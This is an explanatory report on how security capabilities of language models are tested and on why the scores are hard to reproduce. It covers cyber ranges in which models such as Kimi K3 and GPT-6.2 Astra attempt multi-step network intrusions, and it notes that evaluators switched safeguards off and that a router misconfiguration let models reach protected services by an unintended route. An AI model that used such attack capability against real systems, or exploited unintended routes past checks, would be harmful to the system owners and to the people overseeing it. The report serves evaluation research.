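# Reproducible metrics for the security capabilities of language models: knowledge tests and agentic tests

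## What security test suites for language models contain

A large language model is a program that produces text, and the leading ones can also write code and operate a computer. A model that finds flaws in software is useful both to engineers who repair them and to intruders who exploit them, so developers and governments want to know how good each new model is at security work. They measure this with test suites, which many publications call benchmarks. A test suite is a set of questions or tasks, together with the instructions, settings, environments and graders needed to run and score them. The result is usually one number for each model, and people who never saw the test use that number to make decisions.

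A language model's security capabilities cover finding flaws in software, exploiting them to gain access or control, moving between machines inside a network, analysing threats, and defending systems. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work across offence and defence, and treats it separately from how well a model resists attacks on itself. The distinction matters when reading scores, because a model can be very good at finding flaws and still be easy to manipulate.

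Security testing programmes also cover biological and chemical weapons. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, evaluates models for cyber, chemical and biological misuse. In biology and chemistry, much of the concern is with what a model knows and can explain to a person who does the laboratory work, and questions are the natural way to test that. But AISI has also tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

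Developers compare the results with risk thresholds they set in advance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that its coming model Astra had done well enough in preliminary evaluations that it could not rule out that level. A percentage on a test suite does not settle whether a model fits such a description, so someone has to argue whether the score means the model has reached the threshold.

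Governments run their own tests, through AISI in the UK and, in the US, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test), external validity (the result carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Test results can also lead to official advice. In December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments after two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's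 hardened cyber range* (2026).

### The parts of a test

In a knowledge test, the model only answers questions, while in an agentic test it uses tools in a computer environment to pursue a goal over many steps. A common type of agentic test is the capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string called the flag. The table shows an invented question and an invented capture-the-flag task, both much easier than anything in a serious test suite.

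| Part | Knowledge question | Capture-the-flag task |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A log shows 4,000 attempts in ten minutes to enter one account, each with a different password. Which measure stops this most directly? (A) Encrypting the backups. (B) Limiting attempts per account. (C) Renewing the site's certificate. (D) Moving the log to another disk. | A folder holds one text file. Somebody has moved every letter in it the same number of places along the alphabet. The flag is in the text. |
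| Instruction | "Answer with one letter." | "Find the flag, which begins with the word FLAG, and submit it." |
| Environment | None | An isolated virtual machine with the folder, a command line and no internet connection |
| Scaffold | A few lines of code that send the question and collect the reply | A program that runs each command the model writes, returns the output, and ends the run when the model submits the flag or exhausts the budget |
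| Budget | 1,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| Grader | A program that compares the letter with B | A program that compares the submitted string with the flag |
| Metric | Share of correct answers over 300 questions | Share of successful attempts, averaged over 40 tasks with ten attempts at each |

An attempt is one complete run of a model on one item. An attempt at the question ends after a single reply. In an attempt at the capture-the-flag task, the model might first write a command to list the folder, which the scaffold runs, returning the file's name. The model then writes a command to display the file's text, which is gibberish. Next, it writes a short program that shifts the letters by each of the 25 possible amounts and prints the results. One result is readable English containing the flag, which the model submits. If it had misread the output, it could have tried again until the budget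 ran out. The grader checks only the submitted string, so a flag that the model found by an unintended route would also pass.

The budget is in tokens because models read and write text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In an agentic test, the budget limits everything the model reads and writes in one attempt, including tool output, and hard tasks use many tokens. When OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network that prompted the December warning, its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost 168 dollars, according to Help Net Security. An evaluator who had stopped every run at ten million tokens would very likely have published a different result for the same model.

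A suite's settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the letter B a probability of 80 per cent and the letter D 20 per cent. At temperature 0.5, B's probability rises to about 94 per cent, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 67 per cent. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs can still vary from run to run, for instance because of the way a provider batches requests. A model can therefore pass an item once and fail it an hour later with no change in its ability, so evaluators have it attempt each item several times.

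Each of the two invented items has one right answer, which a simple program can check. A person or another language model grades open-ended answers, such as a written analysis of how an intruder got in, using a rubric that sets explicit criteria for each scoring level.

Capture-the-flag tasks tend to isolate one skill, but an intrusion requires many skills in sequence. AISI therefore runs both cyber ranges and narrow cyber tasks that each test a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where a model can attempt a multi-step attack from start to finish. It has the same parts as the small exercise in the table, but on a larger scale. The environment may contain twenty machines, the budget may be as high as 100 million tokens, and the metric may be the number of steps completed.

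### A published result: Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it and the developer cannot withdraw it. After the release, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and on 23 July they published a preliminary assessment of its cyber capabilities with results from two suites (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

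ExploitBench, a public suite from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 tasks. Each gives the model a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets from reproducing a crash towards arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and GLM-5.2, which had been the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Its score must therefore consist of credit for earlier stages, and does not mean that it can build about a third of the attacks.

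The other suite was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack once. That run accounts for 32 of the roughly 170 steps completed, so the other nine attempts reached about step 15 on average. Kimi K3's success rate is therefore 53 per cent when measured by steps and 10 per cent when measured by completed attacks.

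UK AISI and CAISI drew three charts. One compares the models' ExploitBench scores, another shows the number of tasks on which each model reached each stage, and the third places the models on a common scale of cyber capability over time. The evaluators build this scale with a statistical method that draws on item response theory. It uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate how hard the tasks are and how able the models are. A 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. The third chart begins in early 2025, and its lines for US and Chinese models both rise, according to The Decoder's news report *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

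The error bars on the ExploitBench scores and the capability estimates show 95 per cent confidence intervals. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Kimi K3's bar on the capability chart is longer than those of other models because its estimate rests on ExploitBench alone, while theirs rest on more tasks from more areas of security. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's solve rate. If the attempts are independent, one complete attack in ten is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with an underlying solve rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. In earlier tests of The Last Ones, the two strongest models solved it in six and seven attempts out of ten, a difference too small to rank them.

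"The true value" can mean two things. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the expected performance on exactly the items in the suite, from generalized accuracy, the expected performance on the wider population of similar items. For ExploitBench, benchmark accuracy covers only these 41 flaws in V8, while generalized accuracy covers flaws of that sort in general. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars because another 41 flaws might have been easier or harder. A reader cannot tell from the caption of the ExploitBench chart which of the two its bars describe.

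The evaluators also switched off the safeguards that make the closed US models refuse some requests, so those scores measure what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison was soon out of date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI suspected contamination, in which the model might have already seen the items or their solutions, and assembled another 20 V8 flaws that had been disclosed more recently.

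### Two questions about a score

To reproduce this number, another evaluator can download ExploitBench, but would also need the same instructions, scaffold, budget and settings, and a copy of the model that behaves in the same way. The last condition can fail because two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. Checking the 17 steps on The Last Ones is even harder for an outsider, since the range is AISI's own. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible as "only beginning to emerge".

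The Last Ones has no active defenders, sets no penalty for actions that would raise an alarm, and contains a route that its builders included for the attacker to find. From Kimi K3's one complete run in ten attempts, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once somebody directs it and gives it initial access. The ten attempts do not support the claim that Kimi K3 can break into companies.

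Answering one of these questions does not answer the other, because a measurement can be reproducible and still wrong. If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kg too high, a woman who weighs 70 kg will see 73 kg every time she steps on it, and so will anyone else who checks the dial. Weighing her a hundred times would not help, because an error bar computed from the scatter of the readings would be tiny but centred on 73 kg.

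A similar problem affected Zero Energy, the range behind the December warning. AISI built it with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and without a planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. But according to Help Net Security, a configuration error in the range's router let a model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended. More runs on the same range would have had the same advantage. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Other features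 of the test may have lowered the result, since AISI thought that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human working with the model could all have improved it.

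## What it means for a score to be reproducible

A measurement is repeatable if the same evaluator, using the same setup, gets the same result within the stated uncertainty. This would be the case if AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 through The Last Ones again, with the same scaffold, budget and machines, and it again reached about step 17. A score is reproducible if another evaluator gets the same result from the same suite and settings, for example if a university group downloaded ExploitBench, copied the original settings and also obtained about 32 per cent. Replicability is a stricter standard, because another team must build a new suite for the same capability, perhaps from flaws in a different browser's engine, and reach the same conclusion, such as that Kimi K3 is behind the strongest US models at turning flaws into attacks. The percentages need not match, since the new flaws may be easier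 or harder.

An evaluator who cannot repeat her own result may have made too few attempts, or her setup may be unstable. If she can repeat it but a colleague elsewhere cannot reproduce it, she may have left something out of the published description. If a new set of test items leads to a different conclusion, the original conclusion may have depended on the particular items used.

Readers have to check what a source means by "reproduced" and "replicated", because usage has changed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing researchers and professionals, awards badges to papers whose results another team has confirmed. It used to write "replicated" when the second team had used the original team's materials, and "reproduced" when the second team had built everything anew. ACM swapped the two words in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) to match other sciences,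 but it left the older papers unchanged. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* also quotes the standard vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, which defines reproducibility as agreement between measurements by different operators, in different places and with different measuring systems. A newly built suite is a different measuring system, so a metrologist may speak of reproducibility where a computer scientist now speaks of replication.

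### Identical outputs or matching success rates

A second evaluator can match the first evaluator's result by obtaining the same text, token for token, or by obtaining different texts that succeed about equally often. A security evaluation needs the success rates to match. Suppose a model solves a task in 30 per cent of attempts, but the server forces every attempt to produce the same text. Ten attempts will then all succeed or all fail, giving no more information than one, and the evaluator will report either 100 per cent or 0. Anyone with the same server will reproduce that figure, but for an attacker who can rephrase the request and try again, the model will succeed in about 30 per cent of attempts.

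Identical outputs are still useful for finding faults. If two evaluators run the same attempt and their transcripts first differ at the 400th token, they know where to look for the difference between their setups. An evaluator who controls the server can give each attempt its own random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Her ten attempts will then differ from one another, but a colleague with an identical server can regenerate each of them.

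Comparing success rates is a weak test of reproducibility when there are few attempts, because almost any two results will agree. Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If a second evaluator saw six complete attacks in ten, and the underlying rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 6 per cent of such comparisons. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the two results would not count as contradictory. ACM accepts a result as confirmed if a second result agrees with it within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment and the differences do not change the paper's main claims. An evaluator should therefore state the tolerance before the second test, and both evaluators should make enough attempts to detect a disagreement.

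A model's score can be reproducible even if its results on individual tasks vary between runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study that tested 14 models, running each task five times. Under identical conditions, the same agent often succeeded at a task in one run and failed it in another. Suppose two agents each score 70 per cent on a set of 100 tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks, and the other has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at every task. Both scores may be reproducible, but a defender could prepare for the first agent by listing the tasks it can do, and could not make such a list for the second. Distinguishing the two agents requires results for each task over several attempts.

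### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same text

At temperature 0, tokens are not chosen at random, yet the same prompt often produces different texts. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. In double precision, a format with about 16 significant digits, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 is 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) is 0. The second calculation gives 0 because the numbers the format can store near −10^16 are 2 apart, so −9,999,999,999,999,999 is rounded to −10^16 and the 1 is lost. Language models usually run in formats with far fewer digits, which makes the rounding coarser.

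A model adds up thousands of products to score the candidates for each token. Servers process several users' requests in batches, and the programs on the graphics processor (GPU) divide the additions among its cores in whatever way is fastest for the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. When a request is alone, two cores each add a pair, giving (a + b) + (c + d). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, giving ((a + b) + c) + d. After rounding, the two totals can differ in their last digits, which can change which token scores highest if two are almost tied.

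*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that identical requests can produce different results because the server's batch size changes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control. Engineers commonly blamed the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish, but the paper argues that this plays no part, since a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same numbers each time.

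The team sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, Feynman's birthplace became "Queens, New York" in 992 texts and "New York City" in eight. The team then replaced the GPU programs with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. To measure the slowdown, they requested 1,000 short texts from a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. The ordinary software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a version with one improved component took 42, about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software.

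Batch size explains only part of the variation. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) sent single requests to an NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, and still got different texts from repeated runs until they switched off one of NVIDIA's routines. In one comparison, a token's score at the 280th step fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead.

In an agentic test the text may be a command, so a small difference can matter more than writing "Queens" instead of "New York City". Qi and colleagues also ran 188 requests from a suite in which models call software functions, and two of the calls, about 1 per cent, changed when the batch changed. If the same share applied independently to each command in an agentic run, a run of 100 commands would have about a two-in-three chance of differing from an earlier run. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had a small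 model answer 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first differing token the two texts had almost nothing in common. In a security test, one run might begin by listing files and the other by looking for running services, after which the model would read different output and make different plans.

Such differences can change the score. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which supposedly deterministic runs of hosted models differed by up to 70 per cent in task score. That figure compares the best run with the worst, so typical pairs of runs must differ by less.

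### What deterministic servers can promise

How much identical outputs slow a server depends on the software and the load. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34 per cent for SGLang, a widely used serving program, after its developers had adopted the batch-invariant method. Gond and colleagues found a much larger slowdown in SGLang, from 931 to about 415 tokens per second, when only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, and it affected all eleven. Their own system generates tokens at full speed, checks them afterwards in blocks of fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token when it finds a difference. Zhao's team instead processes each prompt alone and then fills every batch up to a constant size, which gave 15 to 324 per cent more throughput than batch-invariant programs. Qi's team fixes the arithmetic only for the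 request that needs it. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the serving software must also feed the GPU the same input each time, which stable arithmetic alone does not ensure, because the software may split a long prompt or reuse stored results differently from one run to the next.

These systems make repeatability easier to achieve, but they do much less for reproducibility. Zhao's guarantee does not extend to other hardware, other versions of the GPU programs, another number format or another way of dividing the model among GPUs. Qi's guarantee holds only for one fixed deployment. A second evaluator with different GPUs may therefore get different text even if everything else is the same. With a closed model, neither evaluator controls the server. Agentic tests also vary for reasons outside the model. For example, the output of a command may contain the time of day or a process number, which then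 become part of the model's input. Evaluators of agents therefore have to aim for matching rates rather than identical text.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an evaluator measures a hosted model at 60 per cent in March. In June a colleague copies every setting, calls a model of the same name and gets 45 per cent, with enough attempts to rule out chance. The score fell because the provider changed the model without telling anyone. Her result does not refute the March score, since she measured a different model, but she cannot tell that from the score alone. It would help if both evaluators also ran an open-weight model from the same stored file as a control. If the control's score is the same in June as in March, the suite and scaffold still work, and the difference probably comes from the hosted model. Even then, the weights may be unchanged. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,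 Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve a model in a degraded state, for instance after quantisation (storing its numbers with fewer digits) or because of a bug in the serving software. It advises evaluators to try a small set of items first and investigate any large departure from published scores.

When a provider retires a model and nobody outside has a copy, its scores can no longer be reproduced. An old score may still be sound, and if the evaluator kept the transcripts, other people can grade them again, recompute the average and look for attempts that passed by a forbidden route, but they cannot check whether new attempts would pass at the same rate. Open weights avoid this problem. An evaluator can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that anyone who later runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 can confirm that they have the same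 file.

Evaluators can also disagree about how to score tasks that a provider's filter blocks. Suppose the filter blocks 20 of a suite's 100 tasks and the model solves 48 of the other 80. One evaluator counts the blocked tasks as failures and reports 48 per cent, while another excludes them and reports 60 per cent. Both figures are reproducible, although they differ for the same behaviour. The 48 per cent figure describes what an ordinary customer would get from the product. The model's success rate without the filter could be anywhere from 48 to 68 per cent, depending on how many of the blocked tasks it would have solved. The 60 per cent figure is a good estimate of that rate only if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the rest, and they may not be, because a filter for dangerous requests does not block tasks at random. Measuring what the model can do requires access without the filter,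 which AISI and CAISI had for the closed US models they compared with Kimi K3.

In the last case, two evaluators give the same model the same tasks but use different scaffolds. One provides only a command line, and the model scores 40 per cent. The other adds a file editor and condenses earlier work when the transcript grows long, and the model scores 55 per cent. The second result is not a failed reproduction, because the settings differ, or a replication, because neither evaluator has built a new suite. To learn whether the 40 per cent is reproducible, the second evaluator has to run the first one's scaffold. If the question is whether the model can do at least this much, the lower score does not count against the 55 per cent, because an attacker would also choose the better tools. Comparisons between models are less simple. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation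 and Science holds that evaluators should always grade different models in the same way, but that prompts and settings may have to vary when the aim is to find each model's best performance. Such a comparison is reproducible only if the evaluator reports the prompts and settings used for each model.

### What official guidance asks for

The most detailed American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, which CAISI published as a draft on 30 January 2026. The International Network's guide of July 2026 still links to the draft, so a final version had probably not appeared by then. The draft covers choosing objectives and test suites, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the Princeton University researchers, its practices include documenting protocol settings, tracking results, debugging the test, sharing data for single items as well as averages, and qualifying claims.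 It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The researchers' main recommendation is that the whole document should address reliability, including how consistently an agent performs, rather than treat it as optional. This would include making repeated attempts a basic requirement, because a single run can seriously over- or underestimate an agent. The draft treats the number of attempts per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The case for repeated attempts is strong in agentic security tests, because a single attempt at each task cannot show whether an agent succeeds reliably or was lucky.

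The International Network's guide is more specific about what to keep. It calls for full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and exchanges with the environment, logs from any grader model, the model version and provider, the exact code version, and all relevant settings. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and rejected. The guide excludes agentic tests from its scope, which is a large gap for security work. It notes that many of its practices apply to these tests, but that scaffolds and isolated environments need further treatment.

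The EU's Code of Practice sets out its reproducibility requirement in Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter. To meet it, a developer would need an outside party to rerun the test, or at least to have everything needed to do so.

Another American draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), was open for comment until 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own purposes. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Two organisations that follow it may well design different tests. If they reach the same conclusion about a system, they have evidence of replicability, but neither has reproduced the other's score.

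In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous content, methods of getting past safeguards and test items that developers might train on. Evaluators can give such material to vetted governments or to the developer and tell the public how they made and checked it. The recipients can then reproduce a security score even when the public cannot.

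Current practice falls well short of this. *Evaluation Cards*, which proposes a common reporting format, covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and finds systematic gaps. Leaderboards, company blogs and papers use incompatible formats and omit information that readers need to interpret a score.

### The record to publish

The entries below combine recommendations from the International Network and ISED with a few others, such as the checksum and the count of blocked requests, that are needed for the hard cases.

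| Entry | What it contains | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The capability in question and the purpose of the test, written down beforehand | Readers use the score to answer a question that the test did not address |
| Suite | Name, version, items run, items left out and why | Two scores under one name come from different items |
| Model | Exact version, dates of the attempts, checksum for open weights | A changed model passes for the original |
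| Serving | Provider, longest text the model can take in, quantisation | A degraded copy passes for the full model |
| Settings and prompts | Temperature, reasoning effort, seeds, every instruction word for word | A second evaluator runs a different test without knowing it |
| Scaffold | Code in its exact version, tools, rule for ending a run | Better tools look like a better model |
| Environment | Copies of the virtual machines, software versions, internet access | A software update makes a task easier or impossible |
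| Budget | Limits on tokens and time, attempts per item, number of attempts that hit a limit | A run that the evaluator cut short counts as proof of inability |
| Safeguards | On or off, number of blocked requests, how they entered the score | A refusal counts as inability |
| Grader | Code or rubric; for a model as grader, its version, prompt and logs | The same attempts receive different marks |
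| Tuning | Settings tried and rejected, items used to choose them | The evaluator tunes her setup on the items she reports, and the score does not carry over to new ones |
| Results | Outcome of every attempt at every item, including crashes and reruns, with the formulas for the metric and its confidence interval | Selective reruns raise the score, or equal averages hide different patterns of failure |
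| Transcripts | Everything the model read and wrote | Nobody can check the grading once the provider has retired the model |
| Interests | The evaluator's ties to the developer | A developer's own test passes for an independent one |
| Withheld material | What is missing, why, and who may see it | Readers cannot tell a secret from an oversight |

A small team may not manage all of this, and the International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should prioritize. The strongest candidates are the exact model version, the dates and the transcripts, because a team that has kept its code can still describe the scaffold and the grader a year later, but it can't record what a model did once that model has been retired.

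## Building tests of security knowledge

Knowledge tests are generally easier to reproduce than agentic tests because evaluators don't have to copy a virtual machine, and the grader may only have to compare one letter with another. But if the answer key is wrong, or the right option is usually the longest, every evaluator who runs the test will get the same misleading score. The usefulness of the score therefore depends heavily on how the builders wrote and checked the questions, and on scoring choices that can change a result by tens of points.

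### From a subject to a frozen suite

Test builders first have to decide which knowledge matters. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a public set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) chose its topics by drawing up threat models, which describe how somebody might use a language model to prepare an attack. Their threat model for cybersecurity has four stages: gathering information about the target, finding flaws and building tools to exploit them, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. They put particular weight on the second stage because it often takes the most skill, and because people with far less skill can use an exploit once somebody has packaged it.

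A blueprint sets how many questions to write on each topic. For a suite of 300 questions, a team might choose five topics and three levels of difficulty, and plan 20 questions for each combination. Without such a plan, a suite can end up testing only one kind of ability. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight security suites with ten models and found that in four of them, more than 95 per cent of the questions test recall. One of the four is SecBench, although *RedSage* (2026) describes it as covering logical reasoning as well as knowledge.

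The next step is to write the questions. Li and colleagues paid academics and technical consultants to write WMDP, which cost over $200,000, or about $50 a question. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Because the suite is public, its questions cover knowledge that precedes, is close to or is part of the dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything they considered sensitive. Li and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Two models scored about the same on this set as on the public biology questions, both before and after a procedure meant to erase hazardous knowledge. This suggests that the milder questions can stand in for the sensitive ones, though two models are a small sample.

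Having a language model write questions from standards and reports is much cheaper, and a reviewer can check each answer against the source passage. But the model may misread the passage or write a question that makes no sense without it.

In a pilot, the team runs the draft questions on several models and, ideally, on people with and without security training. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the answer key may be wrong. If every model passes, the question doesn't help to compare them. The pilot should use different models from those the suite will compare, because discarding every question that one model got right would lower that model's score more than the others'. A team that expects to discard a third of its draft questions needs to write 450 to end up with 300.

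Finally, the team freezes the suite by fixing the wording, keys and option order under a version number, and gives any later correction a new number. Builders often neglect this step. Berriche and colleagues found that the number of questions reported matched the number released for only three of the eight suites. WMDP has the same problem. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, while the revised version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) gives 3,668.

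### Where the other suites got their questions

According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote CyberMetric's questions from a large collection of security standards, research papers and books. The full set has about 10,000 questions. Berriche and colleagues used only the 500 that the builders describe as human-validated, and *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) used a set of 2,000 that it describes as expert-validated. A CyberMetric score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the set.

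SecBench took a large portion of its questions from a question-design contest. It reports 47,910 questions, but the public can download only 3,000. Berriche and colleagues counted 661 English multiple-choice questions in the release, while the Llama-3.1 report used 595, so the two evaluations used different sets of English questions.

CTIBench covers threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods. Its 2,500 multiple-choice questions draw on security frameworks, regulations and catalogues of attack techniques, and each is linked to a web page or document. These links make the answer keys easier to check, but only while the pages exist. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) dropped the questions whose sources were no longer accessible, which left 2,338, and drew a random test set of 500 from those. According to *MiST* (2026), AthenaBench extends this work with updated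 data, removal of duplicates and more applied reasoning.

According to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *SecRespond*, CyberSOCEval tests models on malware analysis and threat-intelligence reports, which analysts in a security operations centre handle daily. This is closer to a defender's work than recalling a definition. Wang, Chen and colleagues object that such suites still reduce the job to analysing isolated pieces of evidence, whereas a real analyst has to search a compromised machine for them.

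WMDP's method is the most careful of these as described, but it still let through many items that a model can answer without reading the question.

### Scoring choices that change the number

A program can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token after a prompt ending in "Answer:". The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would more likely have begun its reply with "The". Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses option likelihoods for WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. Alternatively, the model can write a reply, which the program searches for an answer. This is closer to how people use models and leaves room for reasoning, but the program may fail to recognise a correct answer.

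The table shows large effects of single choices in the audit by Berriche and colleagues.

| Choice | Model and suite | One way | The other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answer | Gemma-4 on RedSage-Bench | 86.6% from option probabilities | 45.7% from written replies |
| Source of the answer | Qwen3.6 on RedSage-Bench | 59.2% from option probabilities | 85.9% from written replies |
| Strictness of the match | Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | 80.0% if the reply only has to begin with the answer | 0.3% if it must match exactly |
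| Token limit | GPT-5.4 on SecEval | 81.4% with 16 tokens | 0.3% with 5 tokens |
| Unreadable replies | Gemma-4 on a CTIBench task | 100% if the evaluator drops them | 0.2% if they count as wrong |

Gemma-4 beats Qwen3.6 by 27 points when the program reads probabilities, but loses by 40 when it reads replies. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 per cent because the provider rejects requests for fewer than 16 tokens, so every request failed, and the grader found a few matching letters in the error messages. On the CTIBench task, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were right. With standardised prompts and scoring, Gemma-4 got 70.9 per cent.

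These are extreme cases. The median gap between probability scoring and written replies was 2.8 points among the eight models affected. Small gaps can still reorder a ranking. When Berriche's team standardised the whole procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one suite. The team acknowledges that several of its own choices have reasonable alternatives, so its rankings are not definitive either.

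Prompt wording causes similar problems. CyberMetric's instructions contain a placeholder showing where the answer should go. Because of it, two of the ten models returned mostly empty replies, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed it. SecEval's instructions are to select the correct answers, but some of its questions are worded as if only one were correct. On the 927 questions with several correct options, eight models gave a single letter 10 to 33 per cent of the time and got no credit, even when that letter was correct.

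An evaluator also has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers. The test mostly measures recall unless the model can reason, which lets it work out answers it doesn't remember. Sometimes a software setting prevents reasoning by accident. RedSage-Bench's official settings stop a reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning, before it gave any answer. Letting it finish raised its score by 85.9 points.

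The order of the options can affect a model's score if the model favours one position when it is unsure. Suppose a model knows 60 per cent of the answers and picks A for the rest. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, it scores 70 per cent. If 40 per cent of the right answers are at A, it scores 76 per cent. A builder can prevent this distortion by balancing the positions of the right answers. An evaluator can check for it by asking each question four times, rotating the options so that each one appears in every position, and averaging the results.

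### Refusals

A model cannot refuse a question when a program reads its option probabilities, because the program always picks a letter. With written replies, the evaluator can count refusals as wrong or exclude them from the score, as with tasks that a provider's filter blocks. On four-option questions, the evaluator can also give each refusal a quarter of a point, the expected score of a random guess. If a model refuses 40 of 408 questions and answers 276 of the other 368 correctly, these three rules give scores of 67.6, 75.0 and 70.1 per cent respectively.

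Refusals are sometimes too rare to affect a score much. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7 per cent of WMDP's chemistry questions, or about seven. Changing how refusals are scored would move its score of 73.3 per cent by little more than a point, well within the margin of error of 4.3 points.

A model can also withhold knowledge without refusing. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* describes a safety system that had GPT-4 choose an option at random whenever a question might involve hazardous information. GPT-4's score on the chemistry questions fell from 69 to 43 per cent, although its knowledge had not changed. If it would otherwise have answered the affected questions with its usual accuracy, it must have guessed on about 59 per cent of the set. An evaluator who wants to measure what the model knows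 has to switch off such a system, as with a provider's filter.

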